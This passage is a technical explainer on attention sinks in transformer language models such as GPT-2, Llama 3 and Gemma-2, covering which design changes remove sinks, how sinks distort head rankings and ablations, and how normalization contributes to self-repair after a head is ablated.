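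Gemma-2 cannot use either mechanism, since it has neither position vectors nor query biases. Ran-Milo and colleagues note that sinks also occur in models without query biases, without MLPs or without position encoding, and infer that sinks form differently in different architectures. They didn't trace the mechanism in any other model. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B shows one way a sink can form without a query bias, because a query that is nearly the same for every token can replace it.

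In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) distinguish the two implementations by counting the heads that give the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. On ordinary text, 77% of heads in GPT-2 XL and 99% in Llama 3 8B did so. When the input was one token repeated, the share was still 62% in GPT-2 XL but zero in Llama 3 8B. GPT-2's position vectors mark the first token even when every token is the same, but in a rotary model the residual stream is then identical at every position, so nothing marks the first one.

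### Which design changes remove sinks?

Gu and colleagues also trained small Llama-style models, with about 60 million parameters besides the embeddings, and changed one thing at a time. The table gives the percentage of heads with a sink on the first token:

| Change | Heads with a sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (RoPE, softmax) | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| No position encoding | 20.4% | 3.81 |
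| Learned position vectors | 33.1% | 3.79 |
| Fixed penalty for distance (ALiBi) | 20.8% | 3.71 |
| Normalization after each residual addition | 13.5% | Not given |
| Weight decay of 0.5 instead of 0.1 | 41.1% | 3.80 |
| Extra learned key with a value of zero | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Sigmoid, weights scaled to sum to one | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid, weights not scaled | 0.4% | 3.70 |

Sinks appeared with every position encoding, so the sink role doesn't depend on RoPE. They almost disappeared when attention weights no longer had to sum to one. In a pair of models with a billion parameters, replacing the softmax with an unscaled sigmoid reduced the sink share from 45% to 2.5%, and loss was slightly higher (3.10 instead of 3.07). Ran-Milo's *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) also ties sinks to the softmax, for tasks in which the model must respond only to a trigger.

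The extra key suggests that a sink lets a head place attention where it won't affect the output. The key was the same for every text and contributed nothing to a head's output. The sink was on this key in 73% of heads and on the first token in none. When Gu and colleagues gave the key a large fixed value instead of zero, the sink moved back to the first token, presumably because attending to the extra key now had unwanted effects.

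Output gates also let a head stay inactive without a sink. Ran-Milo and colleagues list the Qwen team's 2025 paper on gated attention among reports of models with little or no sink. They also cite Barbero and others (2025), who argue that sinks keep the vectors of different tokens from mixing too much. If so, removing sinks could change more than where idle heads attend.

Raising the weight decay, a training setting, affected attention sinks more than any change of position encoding did. Llama 3 8B's stronger sinks are therefore not evidence that RoPE strengthens sinks compared with GPT-2's position vectors, and in the controlled runs RoPE gave weaker sinks than those vectors did.

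These runs don't show what happens in Gemma-2. The normalization that Gu and colleagues tested rescales the entire residual stream after each addition, whereas Gemma-2's post-norm rescales only the layer's output before adding it. In Gemma-2, a sink can make one head's output small relative to the other heads in its layer, but it can't make the whole layer's output small, because the post-norm scales up a small sum. Later layers could learn to ignore that output if it is always about the same vector, but nobody seems to have checked.

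Gemma-2's local layers also can no longer attend to BOS after 4,096 tokens. In Gu and colleagues' models with a limited window, the first token in the window did not usually become a new sink, and training with a small enough window prevented sinks. Head behavior in Gemma-2's local layers could therefore change partway through a long text, and measurements on short prompts would not show the change.

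### How sinks mislead head rankings

Ranking heads by how much attention they give a token treats attention to BOS as if it were meaningful. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's values are much shorter than those of other tokens, so heads copy little from it. One can correct for this by weighting attention by what the head would write. For Gemma-2, with the notation used for direct logit attribution, the weighted attention is

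$$A_{ij}\, \frac{\lVert G_2 W_{OV} G_1 x_j \rVert}{r(x_j)}$$

This quantity is useful for comparing the tokens that one head attends to, but the post-norm makes it less useful for comparing heads in different layers.

Sinks also lower the scores of heads that are active only some of the time. Suppose an induction head gives 60% of its attention to BOS and 36% to the right token. Its prefix-matching score is 0.36, but it gives the right token 90% of the attention that doesn't go to BOS. Gemma-2-2B has several heads with prefix-matching scores around 0.35, and the raw score doesn't distinguish weak induction heads from strong ones that are partly idle. Dividing each weight by $1 - A_{i0}$, the attention left over after BOS, separates these cases. The result becomes unreliable when BOS gets nearly all the attention, so one should set a minimum, such as 10% of attention going elsewhere.

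Averaging over positions is also a problem because, in many models, the first token's residual-stream vector is far longer than those of other tokens. When Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from GPT-2, they used a training penalty to keep the vectors at different positions similar in length, and had to exclude the first token when setting the penalty's target. Averages of residual-stream lengths or normalization denominators should exclude it too.

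An ablation can also damage the sink by accident. Changing the BOS token, or its keys in one KV head, affects every head that uses that sink, including heads with no part in the task. Reporting how much attention goes to BOS before and after any ablation that touches the first position would help reveal this damage.

### Self-repair after an ablation

Removing a head can cause later components to change their behavior and make up for part of the loss, which is called self-repair. If a head directly adds 2 to the logit of "Mary", but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.5, the rest of the model has made up for 1.5, or 75%. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are the best-known example.

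*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text, though it was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. The paper traced part of the repair to the final LayerNorm, which could restore up to 30% of a head's direct effect, and part to small sets of MLP neurons.

The LayerNorm part doesn't require learned backup. If a head's output increases the residual stream's norm, removing the head reduces the norm, and the final normalization then scales up what remains. Like the error in direct logit attribution, this effect can be much smaller for a logit difference than for a single logit, so the 30% figure may not hold for IOI.

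Baroni and colleagues' versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm could isolate LayerNorm's contribution to self-repair, because any self-repair left in those models must come from attention heads or MLPs. The right comparison is with their control models, since the extra training might change how the backup heads behave.

RMSNorm rescales the stream in the same way, so Gemma-2's final normalization can also contribute to self-repair. Its post-norm could increase or reduce self-repair, depending on which heads share a layer. Suppose one head in a layer adds 3 in the direction of "Mary", a second adds 1 in the same direction, and the rest of the layer adds 4 in an unrelated direction. Removing the first head makes the post-norm scale up the second, which offsets 12% of the reduction in the "Mary" direction. If the second head subtracts 1 instead, the post-norm scales up that negative contribution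 and makes the reduction 3% larger.

The post-norm also limits how later layers can respond. In GPT-2, a backup head can write a longer vector when a name mover is missing. In Gemma-2, it can gain influence only by taking a larger share of its layer's output. For example, if a backup head writes 1 toward "Mary" and the rest of its layer writes 4 in another direction, the post-norm turns these into 0.34 and 1.37. If the backup head then writes 4, both become 1, so it helps with "Mary" but weakens the other heads' output. Gemma-2 also normalizes each MLP's output, so the same limit applies when neurons compensate.

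None of this shows whether Gemma-2-2B repairs itself more or less than GPT-2, because the size of the effect depends on what its heads learned during training. It can be measured by removing a head's output four times, allowing more of the model to respond each time:

1. Keep all normalization denominators and all later layers at their original values.
2. Let the post-norm of the head's own layer recompute.
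3. Let the final normalization recompute too.
4. Let all later layers recompute.

The differences between successive runs give the contributions of the post-norm, the final normalization and the later layers, in that order. Measuring the logit difference before the soft-cap avoids mistaking the cap for another source of repair. GPT-2 has no post-norm, so the second step is omitted and the others stay the same.
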